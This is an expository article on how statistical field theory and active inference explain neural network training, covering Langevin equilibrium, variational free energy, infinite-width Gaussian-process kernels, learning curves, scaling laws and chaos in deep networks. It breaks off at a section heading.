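# Statistical field theory and active inference as theories of neural network behaviour

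## What the two frameworks describe, and what "free energy" means in each

Statistical field theory and active inference are theories from outside machine learning that researchers use to explain how artificial neural networks behave. Physicists developed statistical field theory for systems with a very large number of interacting parts, such as magnets, where nobody can follow each part but the averages obey fairly simple laws. A field is a quantity with a value at every point, such as the temperature in a room, and the theory deals with probability distributions over whole fields. Active inference comes from theoretical neuroscience, mainly the work of Karl Friston. It models an animal or a machine as an agent that infers the causes of its sensory input and acts to make its expectations come true. It is based on the free energy principle, a more general claim about systems that persist.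 Both literatures use the phrase "free energy" with much the same mathematics behind it, but this does not mean that the two theories make the same claims.

### Neural networks and two questions about them

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. The simplest kind, the fully connected network, has L layers of N computing units (neurons) each, where L is the depth and N the width. Each neuron multiplies the outputs of the layer below by its weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function. An input x, such as an image, enters at the bottom, and an output f(x) leaves at the top. Language models use a more complicated arrangement, the transformer, which is also a function of its input and weights.

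Training starts from random weights and adjusts them to fit examples. Each example x has a desired output y, and the loss measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones, commonly as the sum or average of the squared differences. Gradient descent lowers the loss by repeatedly moving all the weights a small step in the direction that reduces it most steeply. The learning rate sets the size of the step. In practice, the program estimates the slope from a small random batch of examples at each step, a procedure called stochastic gradient descent. Programmers often add weight decay, a penalty on large weights.

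Halverson (2025), in *Oxford Lectures on Physics for AI*, builds his account on the question of what a network trained in this way predicts. For fixed weights, the answer is f(x). But the starting weights were drawn at random, another draw would have led to another function, and there is no reason to prefer one draw to another. Halverson concludes that the single prediction cannot be the fundamental quantity, and he replaces it with averages over many networks, such as the mean output, its variance, and the correlation between the outputs on two inputs. Helias, Lindner and colleagues (2026), in *Lecture notes*, contrast this focus on the average case with statistical learning theory, the older mathematical theory of generalisation, which gives rigorous guarantees for the worst case.

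Averaging also eases a difficulty that Ringel, Rubin and colleagues (2025) raise about their own programme in *Applications of Statistical Field Theory in Deep Learning*, which is that a theory simple enough to solve seems too simple to be true. If a linear equation described every trained transformer, transformers would be equivalent to linear models, which people have studied for decades and which do not perform as transformers do. They respond with an analogy to 3-SAT, a family of logical puzzles for which nobody knows a method that solves every case quickly. Physicists can nonetheless predict whether a typical large puzzle has a solution from a single number, the ratio of constraints to variables. A theory of this kind describes only the typical case, and a particular network may depart from it.

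Active inference instead describes a system by what it would have to believe and want in order to behave as it does. The modeller writes down a generative model, a joint probability distribution over hidden causes and observations, and treats the system's behaviour as inference with that model. The modeller represents preferences as outcomes that the agent expects. *Learning action-oriented models through active inference* uses "belief" to mean a probabilistic representation of unknown variables, which need not be a belief in the cognitive sense.

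### Boltzmann distribution, partition function, action

Take a system with states s, each with an energy E(s), at a temperature T (in units of energy). In equilibrium the probability of each state follows the Boltzmann distribution:

p(s) = exp(−E(s)/T) / Z, with Z = Σ exp(−E(s)/T) over all states.

The partition function Z makes the probabilities sum to one. Physicists also use it to calculate averages. If they add a small extra term to the energy, the resulting change in ln Z gives the average of that term.

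The entropy H(p) = −Σ p(s) ln p(s) measures how spread out a distribution p is. It is zero when one state is certain and largest when all states are equally likely. The Kullback-Leibler divergence KL(q‖p) = Σ q(s) ln[q(s)/p(s)] measures how far a distribution q is from p. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two are equal.

Why should exponentials of energy turn up so widely? Gottwald and Braun (2020), in *The two kinds of free energy and the Bayesian revolution*, give the counting argument. Throw a very large number of dice and suppose that the average number of dots comes out at 2 instead of the usual 3.5. Many combinations of ones, twos and so on have that average, but some of them can come about in far more ways than others. For a large number of dice, the logarithm of the number of ways, per die, approaches the entropy. The most typical outcome is therefore the one with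 the highest entropy among those with the right average, and it has the Boltzmann form with the number of dots as energy. One reaches the same distribution by minimising

F(p) = mean energy − T × entropy.

At low T the first term dominates and the probability concentrates in the state of lowest energy, while at high T the probability spreads evenly across the states. The minimum value of F is −T ln Z.

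Field theorists use this formula with functions in place of states. They write the probability density of a function f as proportional to exp(−S[f]), where S, the action, replaces energy divided by temperature. The partition function is then an integral over all functions.

### Training with noise

The Boltzmann distribution enters neural network theory through a version of gradient descent with added noise, Langevin training. The program computes the slope of the loss on the whole training set and gives every weight a small random kick at each step:

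change in weights = −η × slope + √(2Tη) × random number.

Here η is the learning rate, the random numbers come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and T sets the strength of the kicks. The weights never settle. They roll downhill and the kicks push them back up, until in the long run the probability of finding them at a given setting θ no longer changes:

P(θ) ∝ exp(−loss(θ)/T).

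Helias and colleagues derive this from the Fokker-Planck equation, which tracks how a probability distribution moves over time. With a single weight the argument is short. Picture a crowd of networks, each at its own value of θ. The slope of the loss drives them downhill, a flow proportional to −loss′(θ) × P(θ). The kicks spread them from crowded regions to thin ones, a flow proportional to −T × P′(θ). In a steady state these flows must cancel at every point, since otherwise networks would stream off towards infinite weights. Cancellation means P′/P = −loss′/T, and the exponential solves that equation. (They write the exponent as −2 × loss/D, where D is the variance of the noise, so T is D/2.)

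With squared errors and weight decay, the exponential splits into two factors. The first is the probability of the training data if each desired output were the network's output plus Gaussian noise of variance T. The second is a Gaussian prior over the weights, which gives the probability of each weight setting before any data. By Bayes' rule, their normalised product is the posterior, the probability of each weight setting given the data. A network trained in this idealised way is therefore one random draw from the posterior.

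Ringel and colleagues next pass from weights to functions, by lumping together all weight settings that give the same outputs. The action then has two terms:

S[f] = Σ(f(x) − y)²/2T − ln P₀(f),

where P₀(f) is the probability that a network with weights drawn from the prior computes f. They read the first term as an energy, the misfit to the data. The second they read as an entropy, because P₀(f) measures how much of weight space yields the function f. This bears on an old puzzle, why networks with many more weights than training examples do not simply pick one of the countless functions that fit the examples and go wrong everywhere else. On their account such erratic functions occupy very little of weight space, so noisy training seldom finds them. They add that the same bias probably affects every noisy gradient method, since it belongs to the network more than to the algorithm. That extension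 is plausible, but the equilibrium argument does not prove it.

Real training may not reach the equilibrium that this approach assumes. Ringel and colleagues concede that weights may diffuse slowly through the large region where the loss is almost zero. In response, they point to simulations in which quantities such as the network's outputs relax about as fast as the loss does, and to several studies in which the equilibrium formula accurately predicted the behaviour of trained networks. Those networks, however, were trained with a low learning rate and used the full training set at every step. Helias and colleagues give curriculum learning, in which the order of the examples matters, as an example of something that cannot be studied from the stationary state alone.

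The noise also differs in practice, because the randomness in stochastic gradient descent comes from the choice of batch, not from added kicks. *Phase diagram and eigenvalue dynamics of stochastic gradient descent* (2025) identifies an effective temperature proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size, so doubling the learning rate should raise the temperature as much as halving the batch size. This assumes that a stationary distribution exists. The plain Boltzmann form with the loss as energy also requires the noise to be equally strong in all directions, which batch noise is not. *Noise-Driven Exploration and Transient Freezing Select Flat Minima in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2026) studies a model landscape with one flat and one sharp valley, and takes the noise to be proportional to the curvature of the loss. The weights then end up in the flat valley more often than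 exp(−loss/T) predicts.

Thermodynamic reasoning can still work despite some of this mismatch. In *Can Stationary Distributions of Scale-Invariant Neural Networks Be Described by the Thermodynamics*, Sadrtdinov, Lobacheva and colleagues (2025) studied networks whose output depends only on the direction of the weight vector and not on its length r, which is roughly what normalisation layers produce in common architectures. Assuming equal noise in all directions, they matched weight decay to pressure and r²/2 to volume, and obtained the ideal gas law, pressure × volume = constant × temperature. On its own, the law restates their formula for the length at which weight decay balances noise. More tellingly, they report that the framework also predicted how the entropy of the stationary distribution varies with learning rate and weight decay in actual training, where the noise is uneven.

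### Variational free energy and its bound

In active inference, the relevant distribution is over the hidden causes of an observation. Let s be a hidden state, o an observation and p(s,o) the generative model. The surprise of the observation is −ln p(o). *Decision-Making in Repeated Games* gives the example of an elephant in an office, where the probability of seeing one is tiny, so the surprise is large. Computing p(o) exactly requires summing p(s,o) over every hidden state, and realistic models have too many states for this to be feasible. *An active inference theory of wine tasting and expertise* gives the example of a taster who would have to go through all combinations of grape, region and technique to find the probability of one citrus aroma.

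The remedy is to choose a manageable distribution q(s), the approximate belief, and to work with the variational free energy

F(q) = Σ q(s) ln[q(s)/p(s,o)].

Its use rests on Jensen's inequality. The logarithm curves downwards, so the logarithm of an average is never smaller than the average of the logarithms. Multiply and divide by q inside the sum for p(o), and

ln p(o) = ln Σ q(s) × p(s,o)/q(s) ≥ Σ q(s) ln[p(s,o)/q(s)] = −F(q).

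So F(q) is never less than the surprise. It exceeds the surprise by exactly KL(q‖p(s|o)), the divergence of the belief from the true posterior, which is zero when the two agree. An agent can therefore improve its belief by lowering F, without computing p(o). It can also lower F by learning, which changes the model, or by acting to change what it observes.

Suppose a noise at the door comes from either a visitor or the wind, and before the noise each is equally likely. A visitor makes such a noise with probability 0.8, the wind with probability 0.2. The joint probabilities are 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 and 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, so the noise has probability p(o) = 0.5 and the surprise is ln 2 = 0.693 nats (units of information in natural logarithms). By Bayes' rule, the posterior is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8 for the visitor and 0.2 for the wind. If an agent keeps its 50/50 belief after the noise, F = 0.5 ln(0.5/0.4)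 + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.1) = 0.916. If it updates to the posterior, F falls to 0.693, which equals the surprise and is the lowest value any belief can give.

A physicist would do the same sum under other names. Let the two states have energies −ln p(s,o), which are 0.916 for the visitor and 2.303 for the wind, at temperature 1. The partition function is 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5, the Boltzmann probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2, and −ln Z is 0.693. F is again mean energy minus entropy:

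| Belief (visitor / wind) | Mean energy | Entropy | F |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 / 50 | 1.609 | 0.693 | 0.916 |
| 80 / 20 | 1.194 | 0.500 | 0.693 |
| 100 / 0 | 0.916 | 0 | 0.916 |

The 0.001 discrepancy in the middle row is due to rounding. With these numbers, complete certainty that there is a visitor scores exactly as badly as complete indecision, because the certain belief has the lowest possible energy but no entropy.

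### One name for several quantities

The term "free energy" comes from thermodynamics. Helmholtz free energy is E − TS, where E is the system's internal energy, T its temperature and S its thermodynamic entropy. It is the most work that can be extracted from a system at constant temperature and volume. Molecules all moving in one direction can drive a turbine, but only part of the same energy is usable when their motion is random. For a network under Langevin training, the counterpart is the mean loss minus T times the entropy of the weight distribution. This quantity does not represent extractable work, and T is a parameter set in the program rather than a physical temperature.

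In Bayesian statistics, "free energy" often means the negative log evidence, −ln p(data), with all the unknowns summed out. In the example, it is 0.693. This quantity grows with the number of data points, and its growth includes a logarithmic term. Singular learning theory, the Bayesian theory of models in which many weight settings compute the same function, uses the coefficient of that term to measure a network's effective complexity. Variational free energy depends on the model, the data and a belief q, and it equals the negative log evidence only when q is the exact posterior. Active inference adds an expected free energy, which scores plans and needs separate treatment.

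Gottwald and Braun warn against reading too much physics into variational free energy. They class it as a measure of error between a belief and a reference function, and point out that one could design many other measures with the same minimum. In their view, saying that a belief minimises variational free energy is like saying that a number minimises its squared distance from a given value, so how informative the statement is depends on the reference function.

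### Common ancestry

The formulas resemble each other because they share an origin. In the 1950s, Richard Feynman could not compute the partition function for an electron moving through a crystal, so he replaced the true action with a simpler trial action and used Jensen's inequality to bound the answer. His trial action corresponds to the belief q, and his −ln Z to the surprise. In *Lattice Field Theory for a network of real neurons*, Franchini and Bardella (2026) repeat the derivation with an action for the firing of biological neurons recorded by implanted electrodes, and link the resulting bound to the free energy principle. They describe the application to trained artificial networks as "still largely unexplored".

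Boltzmann machines brought the physics into machine learning in the 1980s. They are relatives of the Hopfield network whose binary neurons switch on and off at random, so that their joint states follow a Boltzmann distribution. Learning was slow because it required the derivative of the partition function, and therefore long simulations to reach equilibrium. Variational bounds offered a way to avoid this difficulty. In *A View of the EM Algorithm*, Neal and Hinton applied them to expectation maximisation, a standard method for fitting models with unobserved variables. The method alternates between working out the distribution of the unobserved variables and adjusting the parameters. Neal and Hinton showed that both steps increase the same function, which resembles a negative free energy. This result justified variants that save computation by doing only part of a step at a time.

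The Helmholtz machine of Dayan, Hinton, Neal and Zemel used the bound in a model of perception. One set of connections runs from the input up to hidden causes, another runs from hidden causes down to simulated input, and training lowers variational free energy. In the nineteenth century, Hermann von Helmholtz had proposed that perceivers match their sensations against an internal model. He had also invented the free energy of thermodynamics, but Gottwald and Braun note that he never connected the two ideas. Friston later brought the variational method into neuroscience, and *Improving the Minimum Free Energy Principle to the Maximum Information Efficiency Principle* traces this development back to Hinton's work of 1993.

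### Where the shared mathematics stops

The two theories derive from the same bound, but this does not make them agree about networks, because any distribution that gives every state some probability can be written in Boltzmann form. This only requires defining the energy of each state as −ln p and setting T to 1. A theory therefore makes a claim about the world only if it specifies the energy independently of the distribution. In the field theory of Langevin training, the energy is the loss, which the programmer wrote down beforehand. Training a few hundred networks and comparing the mean and spread of their outputs with the calculation could prove the theory wrong. In active inference, the energy is −ln p(s,o), from a generative model that the modeller attributes to the system. Gottwald and Braun distinguish models that are meant to represent what an agent actually computes from "as if"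 models, which only reproduce its behaviour. A good fit to behaviour does not by itself show which kind of model is correct.

The two frameworks also differ in what their distributions describe. If a hundred copies of a system obey the 80/20 distribution from the example in the physicist's sense, about eighty are in one state and twenty in the other at any moment, and none of them represents any odds. In active inference, all hundred could be in the same internal state, which encodes odds of four to one about something outside the system. The posterior of Langevin training is of the physicist's kind. It describes an ensemble of trained networks, and Helias and colleagues suggest training several to estimate the uncertainty of an output. Each network in the ensemble has one definite set of weights, and the distribution over weights doesn't determine whether the network's activations encode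 anything like a belief about its input.

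## Very wide networks as Gaussian random functions

P₀(f), the probability that random weights produce the function f, has no simple formula for a network of ordinary size. But when the layers are infinitely wide, P₀ becomes a Gaussian distribution over functions, determined by a single kernel K(x, x′). One can then calculate what a network will learn from a given number of examples and compare the result with experiment.

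### Random networks at infinite width

Take a network with one hidden layer of N neurons and independent random weights of mean zero:

f(x) = (1/√N) Σ aᵢ σ(wᵢ·x).

Here σ is the nonlinear function, wᵢ holds the weights into neuron i, and aᵢ is the weight from that neuron to the output. Halverson observes that this is a sum of N independent random functions with the same distribution. By the central limit theorem, a sum of many independent random numbers approaches a normal distribution. The theorem also applies to functions, so the outputs on any fixed list of inputs approach a joint Gaussian distribution as N grows. A random function whose outputs on any such list are jointly Gaussian is called a Gaussian process. Radford Neal published this convergence result for neural networks in 1996.

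The mean of this process is zero, so its covariance fixes everything else:

K(x, x′) = ⟨f(x) f(x′)⟩ = ⟨a²⟩ ⟨σ(w·x) σ(w·x′)⟩,

where the angle brackets denote an average over the random weights. Products of two different neurons drop out because ⟨aᵢaⱼ⟩ is zero, and the N equal terms that remain cancel the factor 1/N. This covariance is therefore correct at any width. Only the Gaussian shape requires a large N.

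Lee and co-authors extended the result to deep networks in 2018. The difficulty is that all neurons in the second hidden layer receive the same first-layer outputs, so they are not obviously independent. For a given first layer, their inputs are Gaussian, with a covariance equal to the average of σ × σ over the first-layer neurons. At finite width this average varies from one random draw to the next. As N grows it settles to a fixed number, the second-layer neurons become independent, and the argument repeats one layer up. With d input numbers and a weight variance of one over the number of incoming connections, the kernel follows a recursion:

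K₀(x, x′) = x·x′/d,

Kₗ₊₁(x, x′) = ⟨σ(u) σ(v)⟩,

where u and v are Gaussian with variances Kₗ(x, x) and Kₗ(x′, x′) and covariance Kₗ(x, x′).

For some nonlinear functions the average has a closed form. Ringel and colleagues give it for the error function, an S-shaped curve:

Kₗ₊₁(x, x′) = (2/π) arcsin[ 2Kₗ(x, x′) / √((1 + 2Kₗ(x, x))(1 + 2Kₗ(x′, x′))) ].

Suppose that under K₀ two inputs each have variance 1 and their covariance is 0.5. In the next layer, each variance is (2/π) arcsin(2/3) = 0.465 and the covariance is (2/π) arcsin(1/3) = 0.216, so the correlation falls from 0.50 to 0.47.

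The same limit exists for other architectures. In convolutional networks, which apply small filters across an image, the number of filters (channels) must go to infinity. In transformers, the number of attention heads, the units that select which parts of a text to combine, must go to infinity. Ringel and colleagues use the limit mainly as a starting point, noting that networks in practice rarely reach it.

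A Gaussian density has a quadratic action:

S₀[f] = ½ ∫∫ f(x) K⁻¹(x, x′) f(x′),

where K⁻¹ is the inverse of the kernel and the integrals run over the distribution of inputs. Physicists call a field with such an action free, because its particles pass through one another without interacting. An interaction would need a higher power, such as f⁴. In a free theory with mean zero, K determines every other average. The average product of four outputs, for instance, is K(1,2)K(3,4) + K(1,3)K(2,4) + K(1,4)K(2,3), one term for each way of pairing them. A random network of finite width departs from this rule by an amount of order 1/N.

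### Two training procedures, two kernels

Suppose that noisy training with weight decay has reached equilibrium. With a Gaussian P₀, the average output of the trained networks on a new input x₀ is

f(x₀) = Σ K(x₀, xᵤ) [(K + T·I)⁻¹]ᵤᵥ yᵥ,

summed over pairs of training examples u and v, where I is the identity matrix. Statisticians know this as Gaussian process regression. The prediction is a weighted sum of the training answers, and the kernel sets the weights. The noise strength T plays the part of what they call the ridge, a number that keeps the fit from following every training answer exactly. The kernel K in this formula often goes by the name NNGP kernel, for "neural network Gaussian process".

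Gradient flow leads to a different kernel. It is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, and here it has neither noise nor weight decay. By the chain rule, the output on any input x changes at the rate

df(x)/dt = −η Σ Θ(x, xᵤ) (f(xᵤ) − yᵤ), with Θ(x, x′) = Σ [∂f(x)/∂θ] [∂f(x′)/∂θ],

where the second sum runs over all weights θ. Jacot and co-authors introduced Θ, the neural tangent kernel, in 2018. It measures how much a step that corrects the output on x′ also moves the output on x.

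In general Θ depends on the random draw of the initial weights and changes during training, but at infinite width it is the same for every draw and stays constant. Each weight in a wide layer is about 1/√N in size, and changing N of them by only 1/N each, in coordinated directions, is enough to move the output by a finite amount. The weights therefore hardly move relative to their size, so the slopes ∂f/∂θ keep their initial values and Θ stays constant. Θ doesn't depend on the draw because it is a sum over many weights, which averages out the randomness.

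For one hidden layer, Halverson's calculation gives

Θ(x, x′) = ⟨σ(w·x) σ(w·x′)⟩ + ⟨a²⟩ (x·x′) ⟨σ′(w·x) σ′(w·x′)⟩.

The first term comes from the output weights and is the NNGP kernel up to a constant. The second comes from training the hidden weights.

After infinitely long training, the network reproduces every training answer. Its prediction on a new input, averaged over draws of the initial weights, is again that of Gaussian process regression, with Θ in place of K and a ridge of zero. Under gradient flow, the spread around this average comes from the initial random function, which training corrects only as far as the examples determine it, whereas under noisy training the spread is the posterior uncertainty. Helias and colleagues class both limits as "lazy learning", because training changes the distribution of weights only slightly.

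### How much a network learns from P examples

With the Gaussian P₀ inserted, the action for regression on data is

S[f] = ½ ∫∫ f(x) K⁻¹(x, x′) f(x′) + Σ (f(xᵤ) − yᵤ)²/2T.

The first term of the action simplifies when written in terms of the kernel's eigenfunctions φₖ. These are the functions for which averaging K(x, x′)φₖ(x′) over all inputs x′ gives λₖφₖ(x), the same function multiplied by its eigenvalue λₖ. Any function is a sum of eigenfunctions with coefficients fₖ. In a random network these coefficients are independent Gaussian variables with variance λₖ, so this term becomes Σ fₖ²/2λₖ.

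The second term depends on which inputs happen to be in the training set. The simplest approximation replaces the sum over P examples by P times the average over all possible inputs. If yₖ are the coefficients of the target function, the action is then

S = Σ [ fₖ²/2λₖ + P(fₖ − yₖ)²/2T ].

Each eigenfunction now has its own separate problem. Setting the derivative with respect to fₖ to zero gives fₖ/λₖ + P(fₖ − yₖ)/T = 0, and therefore

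fₖ = yₖ × λₖ/(λₖ + T/P).

The factor after yₖ is the fraction of that component which the average trained network has learned. With a ridge of T = 1:

| Eigenvalue | Learned from 10 examples | Learned from 100 examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.50 |

Only the combination λP/T matters, so a component with a tenth of the eigenvalue needs ten times the data.

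Ringel and colleagues restrict this formula to cases where the typical squared error is well below T. It also ignores the differences between one training set of P examples and another, and it fails when T is zero, as under gradient flow. A better calculation averages ln Z over all possible training sets. They do this with the replica method, which averages the product of Q copies of Z on the same data and then lets Q go to zero. The formula for the learned fraction survives, but with an effective ridge in place of T:

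T_eff = T + Σ 1/(P/T_eff + 1/λₖ).

Each term of the sum is the uncertainty that remains about one component after training. For a component too weak to learn, this uncertainty is λₖ. The unlearnable parts of the function therefore act on the learnable parts like extra noise. Ringel and colleagues also obtain this result by renormalisation. They remove the component with the smallest eigenvalue, add that eigenvalue to the ridge, and repeat until the data can resolve all the remaining components.

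For the three eigenvalues in the table, with T = 1 and 10 examples, T_eff is 1.17 and the learned fractions drop slightly, to 0.90, 0.46 and 0.08. Removing the noise (T = 0) and adding a thousand eigenfunctions to the kernel, each with an eigenvalue of 0.001, gives a T_eff of 1.16 and the same three fractions to two decimals. So a network trained without noise can still behave as if it had a substantial ridge, provided its kernel has a long tail of small eigenvalues.

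This derivation assumes that the network's errors across all inputs are roughly Gaussian, which is reasonable when the inputs have many dimensions. In low dimensions the components can mix, and the kernel's eigenfunctions alone no longer determine what the network learns.

### Simple functions and symmetry

Networks in this limit learn components with large eigenvalues first, a tendency known as spectral bias. Under gradient flow, this happens because a small change in the weights produces a large change in the output along an eigenfunction with a large eigenvalue, so the weights need to move less to fit such functions.

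Symmetry helps to identify these functions. The kernel of a fully connected network depends only on the lengths of x and x′ and on their product x·x′, so rotating both inputs leaves it unchanged. If the inputs are also spread evenly over a sphere in d dimensions, rotating an eigenfunction gives another eigenfunction with the same eigenvalue. All d linear functions share one eigenvalue, (d + 2)(d − 1)/2 quadratic functions share another, and the group for polynomials of degree q has on the order of d^q members. The eigenvalues cannot be negative, and they sum to the average of K(x, x), which is about 1. Each eigenvalue in the degree-q group is therefore at most about 1/d^q, and the network needs on the order of d^q examples to learn a function in that group.

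Ringel and colleagues apply this to images. A feature that multiplies the red value of one pixel by the blue values of two neighbours is a polynomial of degree 3. At the common resolution of 224 × 224 pixels in three colours, d is about 150,000, so the estimate for a fully connected network is d³, or about 3 × 10¹⁵ images, far more than anyone has. A convolutional network that looks at separate patches of 27 numbers has a much smaller symmetry group, and its estimate is 27³, or about 20,000 images. This is consistent with convolutional networks doing well on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and fully connected ones doing poorly. Real photographs don't lie evenly on a sphere, but a lower bound by Lavie and Ringel extends the estimate to other data, as long as the target function has a similar average size under both distributions.

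### Predicted and measured learning curves

A learning curve shows test error against the number of examples. Ringel and colleagues compare predicted curves with the results of Gaussian process regression, using a ridge of 10⁻⁸, on four two-class data sets of 10,000 images each, taken from CIFAR (small photographs) and MNIST (handwritten digits). The effective-ridge formula matched the measured errors well, and the simpler formula failed, as expected at such a small ridge. But computing the eigenvalues requires diagonalising a matrix with a row for every example, which they acknowledge takes at least as much computation as the regression itself.

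Karkada, Turnbull and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting kernel regression learning curves from only raw data statistics*, found a way around this for kernels with rotational symmetry. They start from the covariance matrix of the raw data, whose eigenvalues γ₁, γ₂, … give the variance along each principal direction. They propose that the kernel's eigenfunctions are approximately Hermite polynomials in these directions (1, z, (z² − 1)/√2 and so on), and that each eigenvalue is a product of γ's multiplied by a constant that depends on the polynomial's degree. For example, the product of the first and fifth coordinates has eigenvalue c₂γ₁γ₅. They proved this for Gaussian data in two limiting cases.

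They also measured how the target decomposes into these polynomials, which let them predict learning curves on CIFAR-5m, ImageNet and SVHN (photographs of house numbers) without building the kernel matrix. The predictions got worse as the data became simpler, from CIFAR to SVHN to MNIST to tabular data, because simpler data are less Gaussian.

Both comparisons test the theory of kernel regression, not whether trained networks behave like kernel regression. Karkada and colleagues began to test this with three-layer networks whose internal representations were free to change. They trained each network on one polynomial and measured the time until the squared error fell to 0.1. Even though these networks were outside the limit, the kernel's eigenvalues λ predicted the order in which they learned the polynomials. But the time scaled as λ^(−1/2), whereas a frozen kernel would give 1/λ, since the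 error in each component would then decay exponentially at a rate proportional to λ.

### Power laws in the data and in the error

In 2020, Kaplan and co-authors reported that the loss of language models follows scaling laws, falling approximately as a power of the number of parameters and of the amount of training data. Ringel and colleagues, following work by Bahri and co-authors, derive such a law from spectral bias. They assume that the eigenvalues fall as k^−(1+α), where k is the rank of the eigenfunction, and that the squared coefficients of the target fall in the same way.

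With a fixed ridge, the last component that the network learns is roughly the one for which λₖ = T/P. Its rank k* therefore grows as P^(1/(1+α)). The remaining error is the sum of the squared coefficients beyond k*, which is proportional to k*^−α. In terms of the data,

error ∝ P^(−α/(1+α)).

With no ridge, the unlearned tail supplies an effective ridge proportional to k*^−α. The condition λₖ = T_eff/P then makes k* proportional to P, and

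error ∝ P^(−α).

For α = 0.5 the two exponents are 0.33 and 0.5. Ten times as much data cuts the error to 46 per cent of its previous value with the first exponent and to 32 per cent with the second.

A similar argument applies to model size. A network with only M internal features to combine can represent roughly the first M eigenfunctions, and the remaining ones contribute an error proportional to M^−α however much data there is. At zero ridge, error should then fall with the same exponent in model size as in data. In language models the two exponents differ, and Ringel and colleagues acknowledge that the Gaussian process approach does not capture the difference.

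*Renormalization group for deep neural networks* (2025) calculates scaling laws beyond the Gaussian theory and finds agreement with simulations in which one network learns to imitate another. Corrections to the Gaussian theory shrink only as a power of the amount of data P, so they may be significant at any realistic P. An exponent measured over a limited range may therefore differ from the one that the infinite-width theory gives.

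### Deriving an exponent and fitting one

Kaplan and co-authors fitted their exponents to the losses of trained models. Testing the theory requires determining α from the kernel and the data, independently of the learning curve, because one can always choose an α that reproduces a fitted exponent.

*Effective Frontiers* (2026) reports such a comparison for a different kind of theory. It derives the data exponent (a − 1)/a from the tail index a of the data distribution. This is the fixed-ridge formula above with a = 1 + α. For five tail indices between 1.3 and 2.1, the predicted exponents ranged from 0.231 to 0.524 and the measured ones from 0.240 to 0.550. All five measured exponents were higher than predicted, by an average of 0.015.

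For language models trained on real text, the closest thing to a derivation comes from Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*. They measure two properties of a text. The first is how quickly the correlation between two tokens (words or word fragments) falls with the distance n between them, as n^−β. The second is how quickly the uncertainty about the next token approaches its floor as the number n of preceding tokens grows, as n^−γ. With P training tokens, sampling noise has a size of about 1/√P and hides any weaker correlation. A model can therefore use context only up to a distance n* that grows as P^(1/(2β)). The uncertainty that remains at this distance gives

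loss above its floor ∝ P^(−γ/(2β)).

On TinyStories, a set of short machine-written stories, γ = 0.325 and β = 0.88, which gives a predicted exponent of 0.185 ± 0.013. On WikiText, a set of Wikipedia articles, γ = 0.265 and β = 0.94, which gives 0.141 ± 0.025. The researchers then trained small transformers from scratch and fitted exponents to the resulting curves, using a growing number of points. Based on 95 per cent confidence intervals, the fitted exponents were compatible with the prediction at all eight points on WikiText and at up to ten of the first twelve on TinyStories.

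The derivation still relies partly on trained networks. There are too many contexts to count directly, so Cagnetta and colleagues estimated γ from the losses of trained models at different context lengths, and checked that different architectures gave consistent values. The evidence covers only a useful context of a few tens of tokens. They leave open whether the result holds for industrial models, which have trillions of training tokens and far longer contexts.

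Researchers also dispute whether the data determine the exponent at all. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) proposes that general mechanisms determine it, such as the softmax function that turns a model's outputs into probabilities, and that details of the data change only the coefficient. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) likewise cautions that the exponents are not necessarily universal properties of the data. The universality hypothesis implies that different texts should give the same exponent, whereas Cagnetta and colleagues predict different ones. Their predictions for two texts differ by 0.044, about 1.6 times the combined standard error, so more texts are needed to decide the matter.

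### A kernel fixed before any data

The main defect of the infinite-width limit is that its kernel depends on the architecture, the nonlinear function and the variance of the weights, but not on the answers in the training data. If the same infinitely wide network were trained twice on one set of photographs, once to separate cats from dogs and once to separate indoor from outdoor scenes, its hidden layers would end up with the same kernel both times. Halverson complains that training in this limit only interpolates between the examples according to a fixed function, which is not what people usually mean by learning.

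Real networks do change their internal representations, and Ringel and colleagues consider transfer learning the most convincing evidence of this. Engineers take the early layers of a network trained on one task, put new layers on top and train these on a related task, which works because the early layers have learned something useful. Gaussian processes also did about 5 per cent worse than the corresponding finite convolutional networks in careful comparisons on image classification.

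The gap is probably larger for language. Cagnetta and colleagues assume that a model quickly learns to use all the context within the distance n*. They expect this assumption to fail for kernel methods and shallow networks, because the input dimension grows with the context and a fixed kernel would need far too many examples.

Widening a network does not necessarily bring it close to the infinite-width limit, because the number of examples also matters. According to Ringel and colleagues, the corrections to this limit scale in proportion to the amount of data divided by the width N. A layer of ten thousand neurons may therefore be wide enough to treat as infinite with a hundred examples but far too narrow with a million.

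## How signals survive depth, and what finite width adds

Iterating the kernel recursion over many layers shows how a signal changes as it passes through a deep random network. In some networks all inputs look the same after a few dozen layers, while in others even the smallest difference between two inputs grows until they look unrelated. Physicists call the first regime ordered, the second chaotic and the boundary between them critical. Away from the boundary, the top of a very deep network has little usable information about the input, and the network is hard to train with gradient descent. Experiments have largely confirmed the theory's predictions about which networks can be trained. But the theory assumes infinitely wide layers, and the resulting error grows with depth.

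### Chaos in recurrent networks

Sompolinsky, Crisanti and Sommers described the transition in 1988 for a recurrent network, in which every neuron feeds back into the others. The input hᵢ to neuron i changes over time as

dhᵢ/dt = −hᵢ + Σ Jᵢⱼ tanh(hⱼ),

where tanh is an S-shaped function with slope 1 at zero that levels off at −1 and 1. The connections Jᵢⱼ are fixed random numbers with mean zero and variance g²/N. The first term makes activity die away and the second feeds it back. When g is below 1 the network falls silent. When g is above 1 and the network is large, the activity fluctuates irregularly without end, although the equation contains no noise. Two copies that start in almost the same state soon have nothing in common. The rate at which a small difference grows is the Lyapunov exponent, which is negative in the silent phase and positive in the chaotic one.

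This result comes from a mean-field theory in which each neuron receives Gaussian noise whose correlations over time must match those of the activity the neurons produce. With tanh, the Lyapunov exponent rises gradually from zero as g passes 1. According to *Discontinuous transition to chaos in a canonical random neural network* (2024), this gradual rise depends on the shape of the nonlinear function. If the function's slope has a local minimum at zero, so that neurons respond more steeply to moderate inputs than to tiny ones, chaos appears abruptly, with an exponent already well above zero.

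### The stretch factor of a layer

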